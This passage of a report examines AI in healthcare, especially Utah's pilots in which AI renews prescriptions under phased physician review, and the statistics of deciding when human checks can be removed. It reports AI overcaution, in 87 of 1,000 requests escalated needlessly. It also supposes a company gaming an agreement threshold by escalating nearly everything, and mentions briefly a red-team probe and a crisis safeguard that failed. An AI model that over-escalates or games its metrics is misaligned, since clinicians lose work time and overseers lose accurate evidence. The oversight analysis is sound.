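The models scored worst when they could answer freely, but those answers were often more careful than the scores suggest. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The classifying models counted this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A model can also do better when it answers freely. In an asthma case that the researchers created for an earlier experiment,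 Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words.

The right answer was also uncertain. A physician who checked some of the answers disagreed with the original study's judgment that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 52% figure should not be used to estimate how often public chatbots miss emergencies. Their own experiment is also limited because it can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the researchers scored it.

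Both studies scored a single reply, but 60% of the free answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A telephone nurse would wait for the glucose reading and might call back if the line went dead. If a patient using a public chatbot feels too ill to reply, they may stop typing, and nobody will follow up. Real users may also do worse than the written cases suggest. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people left out symptoms and misapplied even correct advice.

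Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of its 50 high-risk responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight of 50 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in eleven of 50 (22%). These figures aren't comparable with the Mount Sinai result because the cases and scoring differed.

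None of this shows whether patients would be better off without the chatbots. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew that such tools are really needed because access to care is limited. Telling someone with ketoacidosis to see a doctor tomorrow is dangerous if they would otherwise have gone to hospital today, but could help if they would otherwise have waited a week. Researchers would have to track what real users do next to find out which happens more often.

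### Treatment from a fixed script

Clinicians already prescribe some mental health software that patients then use with little or no monitoring by clinicians. Kabrel, Stade and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*, give Rejoyn for symptoms of depression, reSET-O for opioid addiction, and several apps in Germany's scheme for prescribing digital treatments as examples.

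These *prescription digital therapeutics* follow a fixed protocol. Developers write the lessons, exercises and possible responses in advance, so testers can go through all of them and a trial can study the same programme that patients will later use. In an open conversation, a chatbot composes each reply anew, so a patient may receive a sentence that nobody has seen before, even if the developers never change the model. The script also limits what patients can say. For example, if they can only rate their mood from one to ten, they cannot start an argument with the software about their medication.

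Kabrel and colleagues consider the safety of these fixed programmes established, but do not think open-ended chatbots are ready to work as independently. They want a clinician or care coordinator to remain responsible for the patient and for any important decision, but not necessarily to watch each conversation. A coordinator might read a report flagged by the software, or a therapist might read a summary before the next session. They would use chatbots where patients now get little or no support, such as on waiting lists, between sessions and after treatment ends. They also warn that checking alerts could fall to coordinators who are already overstretched, leaving patients waiting for a coordinator instead of a therapist.

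Even when a fixed script makes the software predictable, a patient's condition can change unexpectedly. Someone who becomes suicidal halfway through a course for depression may have no way to report it in the programme. Unless the programme includes the right question and sends the answer to somebody, the prescribing clinician may not find out until the next appointment.

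## Prescribing without a doctor in Utah

Clinicians prescribe those programmes to patients. Utah is testing whether software can also authorise prescriptions. In the first test, an AI system made by Doctronic, a New York company founded in 2023, renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

Utah law normally reserves this decision for licensed prescribers. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive a rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and renewals began in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

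### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Doctronic's proposal forms part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties have signed despite its title. A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
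2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, and matches the name to the verified identity. If it can't, it declines the request and offers an email address for technical support.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a service that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
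4. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that the drug calls for.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or hands the case to a physician.
6. An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

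The software must escalate a case that is complicated, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and so can a pharmacist who doubts a renewal. The software can't start a drug or change a dose, and patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician in person or by video.

Each renewal costs the patient $4. Doctronic told Medical Economics (2026) that the fee covers identity checks and retrieving records, although the agreement required it to pay for the identity checks itself. Patients whose requests the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a physician.

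The agreement lists about 190 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion still allows some drugs for which laboratory results are useful. The list includes metformin, several statins and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, and the memo gives kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins and thyroid tests as examples of useful information in a patient's record.

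### Three phases of review

Under the agreement, physicians step back in three phases. In Phase 1, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase 2, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review every decision afterwards. In Phase 3, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts disagree about when Phase 1 ends. The signed agreement sets Phase 1 at 250 patients and Phase 2 at the next 1,000. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the rule used to require 250 prescriptions in total but now requires 250 within each medication group, and that the office must still approve the move to Phase 2.

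The new rule requires far more reviews. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine groups, so if the office uses those groups, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group reaches Phase 2. But the drugs within a group are not equally risky. The group for inflammation and pain contains cetirizine, a common hay fever tablet, and prednisone, a steroid that can weaken bones and raise blood sugar. As the FAQ describes the rule, prednisone could move into Phase 2 after 250 renewals that were mostly for cetirizine, which would provide less evidence about prednisone than 250 renewals of prednisone itself.

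In Phase 2, physicians are on the loop only if they review renewals quickly. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises review "soon after" a prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline. A physician who objects within the hour may be able to stop the pharmacy from dispensing the tablets, but one who objects a week later has to phone a patient who has already been taking them. In Phase 3, the physician is near the loop at best, since the agreement promises immediate attention to urgent cases without setting a time limit.

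A pharmacist still handles every prescription in all three phases and can refuse to dispense it until a physician has looked at it. This helps protect patients from a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, but less so from a bad interview by the AI, because the agreement does not require Doctronic to send the pharmacist the conversation behind the renewal.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* still placed the pilot in Phase 1, where a physician authorised every renewal. Early news reports had described the pilot as prescribing without physicians, which was planned but not yet happening. The office's FAQ sets out the later rule for advancing but does not report that any medication group has advanced.

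The last signature on the agreement is dated 24 October 2025, so its first 12 months ended in October 2026. It continues beyond that only if the office decides to extend it. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ allows up to two.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. The table converts the physicians' verdicts from percentages to numbers per 1,000 requests.

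| AI's decision | Physician's verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted something more, such as a laboratory result, but those renewals were not necessarily wrong or harmful. In the first two monthly reports, Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic assigned these ratings itself, though it used a published scale.

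Without a physician's prior review, all 65 of those prescriptions would have gone to a pharmacy. Monthly sampling would catch few of them. If the AI approved 1,000 renewals in a month and a physician would have questioned 90, a 5% sample would include about four or five of the 90, and a 10% sample about nine. The sample could still show that the AI questions patients too little, but it wouldn't help most of the 90 patients.

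In the 87 overcautious cases, the AI sent a physician a decision that it could apparently have made itself. The office wrote that overcaution was "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it was in no hurry to reduce it. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July that Doctronic often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. As with mammograms, moving the threshold to prevent the 87 unnecessary escalations would probably also prevent some of the 193 necessary ones.

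The most important limit on these figures is that, according to TechTarget, the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Their agreement therefore tests the AI's decision but not the interview that led to it.

As with g-AMIE, a reviewer can't easily notice when the AI has left out a question. If the AI doesn't ask a patient on rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, about signs of bleeding, the reviewer may still agree with the renewal, and the case would then count as a success. Utah could test the interview by having clinicians question a sample of the patients without seeing the AI's notes, or by comparing those notes with full medical records.

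The data also do not support the strongest claims for the system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Politico that it was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. In its proposal to the state, the company relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Oskowitz and his co-founder Matt Pavelle were among the study's authors. Urgent care is a different task from renewing blood pressure tablets, and matching a clinician's plan does not show that the AI is safer than the clinician.

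An outside team that tried to trick the system also found possible weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

### What clinicians do at a renewal

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a new clinical assessment. The prescriber has to decide whether the dose is still right, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. The board warned that without this assessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

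Alan Smith, the board's chair, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that when he sees people after six months, their history or situation has often changed. He was particularly worried about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it.

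Patients can't notice some changes in their health. A man on a blood pressure drug may feel well and answer every question truthfully while his kidneys are failing. The photograph of his bottle is genuine and Surescripts confirms that he collects his tablets on time, but only a blood test would show the problem. The AI asks whether patients have had the recommended tests, but a patient who has had one may not know the result.

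The office's memo describes what a full medical record could add to the Surescripts record:

- results over time, such as blood tests, heart rate and blood pressure
- diagnoses that the patient may not mention, such as bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a recent pregnancy
- allergic reactions after a single dose
- notes from a hospital or specialist who stopped or changed the drug, even though the old prescription still looks active
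- a clinician's worries, for instance that the patient is not taking the drug as prescribed

The office nevertheless decided not to require access to these records. It pointed out that much ordinary prescribing happens without them. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. Requiring access would also exclude many people who might benefit. The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

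The board described how renewals should work and the office described how they often do, so both could be accurate. Which is the fairer comparison for the AI depends on how carefully doctors review renewals, and the office admits that precise national data on this are limited. A trial could compare the AI with the existing renewal queue, but the pilot's figures cover only requests that went through the AI.

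The memo also weakens its own comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them, while the AI has only a typed conversation. The pilot treats long-term illness, for which a patient's earlier results matter most.

The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients, at their first or second visit, to share their records or accept a free video appointment. Patients could refuse both, but the company would have to note why. The memo proposed much tighter conditions for some riskier drugs.

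| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each renewal, and escalate any "yes"; first supply of 30 days; physician visit at about 90 days, then review twice a year; current laboratory results on file |
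| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, physician visit at 60 days, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at 90 days |

These conditions are hard to reconcile with the memo's argument against compulsory records. The office reasoned that records would add little because the list already excluded the drugs for which records mattered most. It then asked for laboratory results for four drugs still on the list. The conditions are a more convincing answer to the board than the general argument, because they match the checks to each drug's dangers. The FAQ confirms that the state has removed flecainide, along with butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets. It does not list the other conditions among the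 changes to the contract.

### Access, cost and the call to suspend the pilot

The state and the company argue that patients suffer when they cannot get a renewal in time. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The office says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The AI is available at any hour and in several languages. A renewal costs far less than a video visit with the company, which it priced at $39 in the proposal.

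In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Pavelle says that failure to take prescribed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and costs the health system $100 billion. The office's memo cites the same number of deaths. These totals cover everyone who doesn't take a drug as prescribed, including people who forget it, can't afford it or dislike its side effects. Easier renewal does little for most of them. Doctronic claims in its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) that trouble getting a renewal in time is one of the most common reasons for missed doses, but the company has a commercial interest in saying so.

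The size of the pilot's benefit is not yet known. About three months in, the office had only anecdotes, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. Phase 1 can't save physicians much time either, since a physician still decides every case. The pilot also doesn't help people who have never managed to see a doctor, because they have no prescription to renew.

In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day, replying that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a physician was reviewing every renewal, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time.

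The state's reply defends Phase 1 well. Suspending the pilot at that stage would have protected few patients from unreviewed prescriptions and would have stopped the collection of evidence. But the board's clinical objection was to renewals without a physician's assessment, which Phases 2 and 3 would allow, and the safety of Phase 1 doesn't resolve that objection.

The board did gain influence over later proposals. It set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the office, and the state now presents clinical proposals to that group before approving them. Outside evaluators approved by the office will also examine new proposals.

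Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raised a different concern in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. The commentary credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, but TechTarget reports that Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a system's maker may be able to change it substantially once people have accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny as at the start.

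The Doctronic agreement allows for this. The company plans regular updates and intends to use clinical outcomes to train the AI further, but the agreement does not require physicians to repeat their reviews after such changes. The office's director can also approve changes to the proposal in writing, after consulting the licensing division. The company's founders told Fortune (2026) that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, if the pilot proved safe. A separate public agreement for each new use would partly address Mello's concern, but it would not cover gradual changes to software that already has approval.

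### Psychiatry, acne and pelvic floor care

Utah has since approved four more pilots. Legion Health's AI renews clinicians' existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants. On 5 October 2026 the state announced the other three, from August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these three could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. The table compares who has to check the work.

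| Company | What the AI does | Review before it takes effect | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 drugs | First 250 prescriptions in each group | Next 1,000 patients afterwards, under the original agreement, then 5–10% monthly |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests afterwards, then a monthly random sample |
| August AI | Renews drugs for stable adults | All renewals in the first phase | Review afterwards in later phases |
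| Nolla Health | Diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients weekly, then at least 10% monthly |
| Expect Fitness | Assigns diagnoses and plans pelvic floor exercises | All plans in the first phase, by physical therapists | Less review only with regulators' written approval |

Legion has a much shorter drug list than Doctronic, with no antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or other controlled drugs. Its AI must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. The Utah Department of Commerce also requires agreement between physicians and the AI to exceed 98% in the first 250 requests and 99% in the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. The Doctronic agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. At the 91% agreement reported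 for Doctronic's recommended renewals, 250 reviews would produce 22 or 23 disagreements.

A 98% agreement rate is easier to interpret alongside the share of requests that the AI escalates. If Legion counts only the renewals its AI recommends, it could meet the standard by escalating all but the simplest cases, which might be safe but would save clinicians little work. The hard stops also work only if the AI recognises the danger. In tests, ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when researchers added irrelevant blood results.

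August AI's pilot resembles Doctronic's. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI's software also checks each request against Surescripts and looks for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. The patient doesn't need to contact the original prescriber.

Nolla's pilot goes further than renewals because the AI issues the first prescription. A renewal relies on a clinician's earlier diagnosis, but here the software makes the diagnosis. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that patients scan their face with an app and enter their medical history. The software then scores the acne, chooses among eight medicines applied to the skin and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. It cannot prescribe tablets, and it must block or escalate patients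 who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

The narrow choice of drugs limits the harm a mistake can do. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app costs about $5 a month and specially mixed medicines about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. John Whyte of the AMA told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising medicine on their own would have to meet very high standards, and that he did not think they could.

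The state has tightened its supervision since the first agreement. For pilots that diagnose and treat, the FAQ requires two independent Utah-licensed physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, a company needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases", which suggests more than the 100 patients HealthDay gives for Nolla's first stage. A severe adverse event at any later stage returns the system to full physician review. Nolla was the first company to meet with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews.

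Expect Fitness prescribes exercises instead of drugs. Women with urinary incontinence, pelvic pain or pelvic floor problems after childbirth complete a questionnaire, and the software uses their answers to assign diagnosis codes and draft a home exercise programme. An unsuitable exercise is unlikely to cause sudden harm. A wrong diagnosis may be more dangerous, because some causes of pelvic pain don't respond to exercise and a questionnaire cannot replace an examination. A physical therapist who reviews only the exercise plan could approve a sensible programme for the wrong condition.

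The next pilots may be in ordinary health systems. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. Hospitals and clinics usually hold their patients' test results and notes, so reviewers in a pilot there could check an AI's interview against the records that Doctronic's reviewers often lacked.

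## How much evidence justifies removing a check

Utah's pilots let software act without prior review once physicians have checked a fixed number of its decisions. For Legion Health's psychiatric renewals, that number is 250. Whether 250 is enough depends on how rare an error the state wants to rule out, how well the physicians spot errors, and what care patients would otherwise get.

### The rule of three

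Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a rare error may not have come up yet. If each case has a chance p of containing a serious error, the chance that n independent cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

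After n cases without a serious error, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. This approximation is very close when the rate is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this *rule of three* when they read about operations with no complications.

A run of 250 cases with no serious errors therefore rules out error rates above 1.2%. The 1,250 cases in the first two phases of Legion's pilot would rule out rates above 0.24%, but at that rate a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would still make 240 serious errors annually. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases.

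The limit rises if reviewers find even one or two errors.

| Serious errors found | Upper limit | After 250 cases | After 1,250 cases | Cases needed to rule out 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.2% | 0.24% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.9% | 0.38% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.5% | 0.50% | 63,000 |

A company that found its first serious error after 29,000 cases would need about 18,000 more clean ones.

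An unsafe system can easily pass a short test. If software makes a serious error in one case in 1,000, it has a 78% chance of getting through 250 cases without one, and a 29% chance of getting through 1,250. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to eight public test sets that check whether AI models give harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of producing none. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set has 2,100.

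Hospitals usually worry about several kinds of serious error at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, points out that separate 95% limits for different errors do not give 95% confidence in all of them together. One remedy is to divide the 5% chance of being wrong among the kinds of error. With five kinds, each needs a 99% limit, which is about 4.6/n after n cases without an error. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for each kind therefore takes about 46,000 error-free cases instead of 30,000.

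### Why the true rate could be higher still

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, that reviewers notice every serious error, and that future patients resemble the ones in the test. Real tests usually don't fully meet any of these assumptions, which makes the system look safer than it is.

Similar cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The test that Wu and colleagues built has 1,100 items, made up of 100 original cases and ten variants of each. The correlation between results for versions of the same case was 0.5 to 0.85, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of versions of each case (here 11) and r is the correlation. By this measure, the 1,100 items provide only as much information as about 115 to 185 independent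 ones. If severe errors cluster as strongly, finding none in all 1,100 items would rule out rates above roughly 2%, instead of the 0.27% that would apply if the items were independent. Similarly, four renewals of the same drug for the same patient are not four independent tests.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch a share d of the serious ones, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). The physicians who reviewed CORA's answers caught about 34% of its errors. With that detection rate, 250 cases without a detected error would rule out only error rates above 3.5%, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take nearly 90,000 cases. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend that someone settle disagreements between the AI and the reviewer. This prevents a reviewer's mistake from counting against the software, but it can't reveal an error that the AI and the reviewer both made.

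An average error rate can hide a higher rate in a small group of patients. If people with severe kidney disease make up 4% of patients, a test of 1,250 cases includes about 50 of them, and finding no errors in those 50 rules out only error rates above 6% for that group. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 for them would take about 750,000 cases overall. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of 14 experts how to run trials of AI that works without a specialist. Their recommendations include deciding beforehand how large a gap between groups would require researchers to modify the system, monitor it or not use it.

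A single software fault can affect thousands of patients. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (Sullivan, 2026) warns that errors can repeat at scale when no clinician reviews each result. A hundred doctors rarely make the same mistake on the same day. But if an update causes software to confuse two units of measurement, every patient whose laboratory uses the second unit may get the wrong dose until somebody notices. Thirty thousand error-free cases from before the update are no evidence against this fault, because the update introduced it.

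### Better than what?

Whether to remove a check depends on the alternative, which could be perfect care, the average clinician, the clinician who is actually available, or no care. Even a well-measured error rate is not enough to decide without that comparison.

No clinician is perfect, so a regulator who demanded perfection would reject systems that are safer than current care. It is more reasonable to compare a system with the average clinician, but that clinician may work in a better hospital than the one that wants the software. Nichol and colleagues surveyed a panel, using eye screening for young people with diabetes as the example. At least 80% of the panellists who rated the statement agreed that researchers must first compare the AI with an ophthalmologist. A few had argued in an earlier round that AI could be valuable without matching an ophthalmologist. Panellists also worried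 that cheap AI could become a lower tier of care for poorer patients.

Sullivan argues for comparing whole pathways of care, including how many people each one reaches, how long they wait and whether they complete a referral. An eye test at a diabetes appointment does well by that standard because far more patients complete it.

"No care" is a fair comparison only where patients would otherwise get none. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (2026), the plan for a Korean trial, compares software with the warning scores that hospitals already use. The researchers rejected a comparison with no monitoring because withholding existing monitoring from patients at risk would be unethical.

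Trials often test whether a new arrangement is acceptably close to the old one, not whether it is better. Researchers must choose the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they will accept, before they see the results. The new arrangement passes if the whole confidence interval stays within the margin. In MASAI, the margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers.

The table applies a margin of five percentage points to invented results. The software detects 85% of patients with a disease, with a 95% confidence interval from 82% to 88%. For simplicity, the other detection rates are known exactly.

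| Comparison | Share detected | Software must detect more than | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfection | 100% | 95% | Fails |
| Average specialist | 90% | 85% | Undecided |
| General doctor on duty | 75% | 70% | Passes |
| No test | 0% | Any figure passes | Passes |

The software is the same in every row. A full comparison would also count false alarms, especially in the last row, because untested patients have no false alarms.

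A hospital deciding whether to remove a check should usually compare the software with the doctor on duty, because that is the care patients will get if the check stays. But understaffing the clinic makes the software look better in this comparison, so the hospital should also publish the comparison with a specialist.

Using a margin repeatedly can also let performance decline over time. If each new version is allowed to be five points worse than the last, three versions could lose 15 points in total without failing a trial. Comparing every version with the original standard prevents these losses from adding up.

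Trials are also too small to settle questions about rare harms. MASAI needed almost 106,000 women to observe 175 interval cancers. A trial would need about 1.75 million patients to measure, with similar precision, a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

### Weighing errors by the harm they do

The calculations so far treat all serious errors as equal. A hospital can compare arrangements more accurately by giving each error a weight for its severity and leaving out errors that somebody reverses in time:

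expected harm = number of errors × severity × share not reversed in time

Wu and colleagues weighted mild errors at 1, moderate errors at 8 and severe errors at 24. The table applies these weights to invented results for 10,000 prescription renewals. The reviewers catch most severe errors but cause some mild ones, such as delaying renewals that were fine.

| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
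| Mild errors | 200 | 100 |
| Moderate errors | 20 | 20 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 8 |
| All errors | 222 | 128 |
| Expected harm if nobody reverses any errors | 408 | 452 |
| Expected harm if staff reverse half of the severe errors | 384 | 356 |

Removing review prevents 94 errors but increases expected harm. If a nurse phones every patient after two days and reverses half of the severe errors in time, removing review becomes the better choice. The call may help a patient whose dose is making her faint, but not one whose blood thinner has already caused a bleed in the brain.

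Whether to remove review also depends on how much weight severe errors get. Wu and colleagues counted a severe error as 24 mild ones because this gave a stable ranking of AI models, not because patients see the harm that way. With the nurse's calls, removing review reduces harm only if a severe error counts for less than about 33 mild ones. Anyone who thinks a death is worse than 33 mild errors would keep the review, so a hospital should agree on the weights before it sees the results.

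It should also allow for errors that have not yet appeared. After 1,250 renewals without a severe error, the severe error rate could still be as high as 24 in 10,000. If there were 24 severe errors instead of eight, and nobody reversed any errors, the expected harm without review would be 836, about twice the harm with review.

Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, propose a simpler safeguard that requires human intervention whenever an action is high-risk or its outcome is irreversible. A hospital could then remove the check for blood pressure tablets and keep it for blood thinners, without agreeing on exactly how bad a death is. Like Utah's hard stops, this works only if the system recognises the dangerous cases.

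### Stepping back in stages

Several groups want hospitals to remove checks gradually. The table sets out four stages, with measures drawn largely from Poursoltan and colleagues. The last column gives examples of results that should return a system to an earlier stage. Each hospital would have to set the exact limits itself.

| Stage | What staff measure | What should send the system back |
|---|---|---|
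| Silent running | Accuracy against later outcomes, differences between patient groups, expected number of alerts | Accuracy below the limit, or a dangerous error that developers cannot fix |
| Review before action | Corrections, review time, disagreements after someone has settled them | A new kind of severe error, or too many justified corrections |
| Review after action | Missed or late escalations, time until staff correct an error | An error that staff find too late to correct, or a growing backlog of reviews |
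| Sampled audit | Serious errors in the sample, patients' outcomes, work left for staff | A severe injury caused by the system, or an error rate above the limit |

Accuracy is easier to measure in silent running, when staff don't see the software's output, because their response to it can't affect what happens to patients. Suppose software flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. In silent running, those 40 develop it. Once doctors act on the alerts, they might prevent 30 of those cases, so only ten of the flagged patients develop sepsis. The software then appears to be right 10% of the time instead of 40%, although it has not changed and patients are better off. A hospital would be wrong to return it to silent running because of that drop.

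Silent running can't show how staff will respond to the output or whether patients will benefit. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found no formal guidance on silent evaluation in health care and wide differences in how researchers report it.

When clinicians review outputs before anyone acts on them, a low rate of corrections may mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers have stopped checking. A hospital could tell which by planting known errors in some outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch, as long as it removes every planted error before it reaches a patient.

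When clinicians review an action only after it has been taken, the speed of the review matters as much as its accuracy, so a hospital needs to set a deadline for reviews. Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not set one.

Sampled audits produce evidence slowly. If software handles 1,000 cases a month and clinicians audit 5% of them, a month with no errors covers 50 cases and rules out only error rates above 6%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take 50 years of audits without an error, or two and a half years if clinicians reviewed every case. A hospital that needs evidence about rare errors should collect most of it before reducing review to a sample.

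Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three levels of *staged autonomy*. At the first, the software only detects problems and alerts people. At the second, it makes recommendations and a human reviews all of them. At the third, it may act within narrow limits under continued supervision. They argue that evidence must justify each step up, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents in general.

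Zabolotnii and colleagues list 16 measures, including the share of outputs that humans change, the share of escalations that were necessary and the time each review takes. But they set no thresholds, so two hospitals with the same results could reach opposite decisions about moving to the next level. They describe the measures as a conceptual framework that still needs testing.

*From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival proposal, IDEAL-AI, which adapts a framework for evaluating new surgical operations. Its five stages are the idea, development on past data, a supervised live pilot, a comparative trial, and long-term monitoring. Teams set the conditions for advancing or stopping before they tune the model, and they test a fixed version in the comparative trial. With software that outlines brain tumours before surgery, for example, teams use the pilot to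 count how often surgeons correct the outline, and can use the trial to measure whether patients have new neurological problems.

IDEAL-AI sets no fixed number of patients for any stage, unlike Utah's 250-case phase. Saini and colleagues want researchers to justify the number by the system's use, how common the outcome is, how precise the estimate must be, and how varied the patients and hospitals are. This approach fits the rule of three better than a single number for every drug, but it also lets a developer argue for a small number. Publishing the highest tolerable error rate in advance would limit this, because anyone could then calculate the minimum number of cases.

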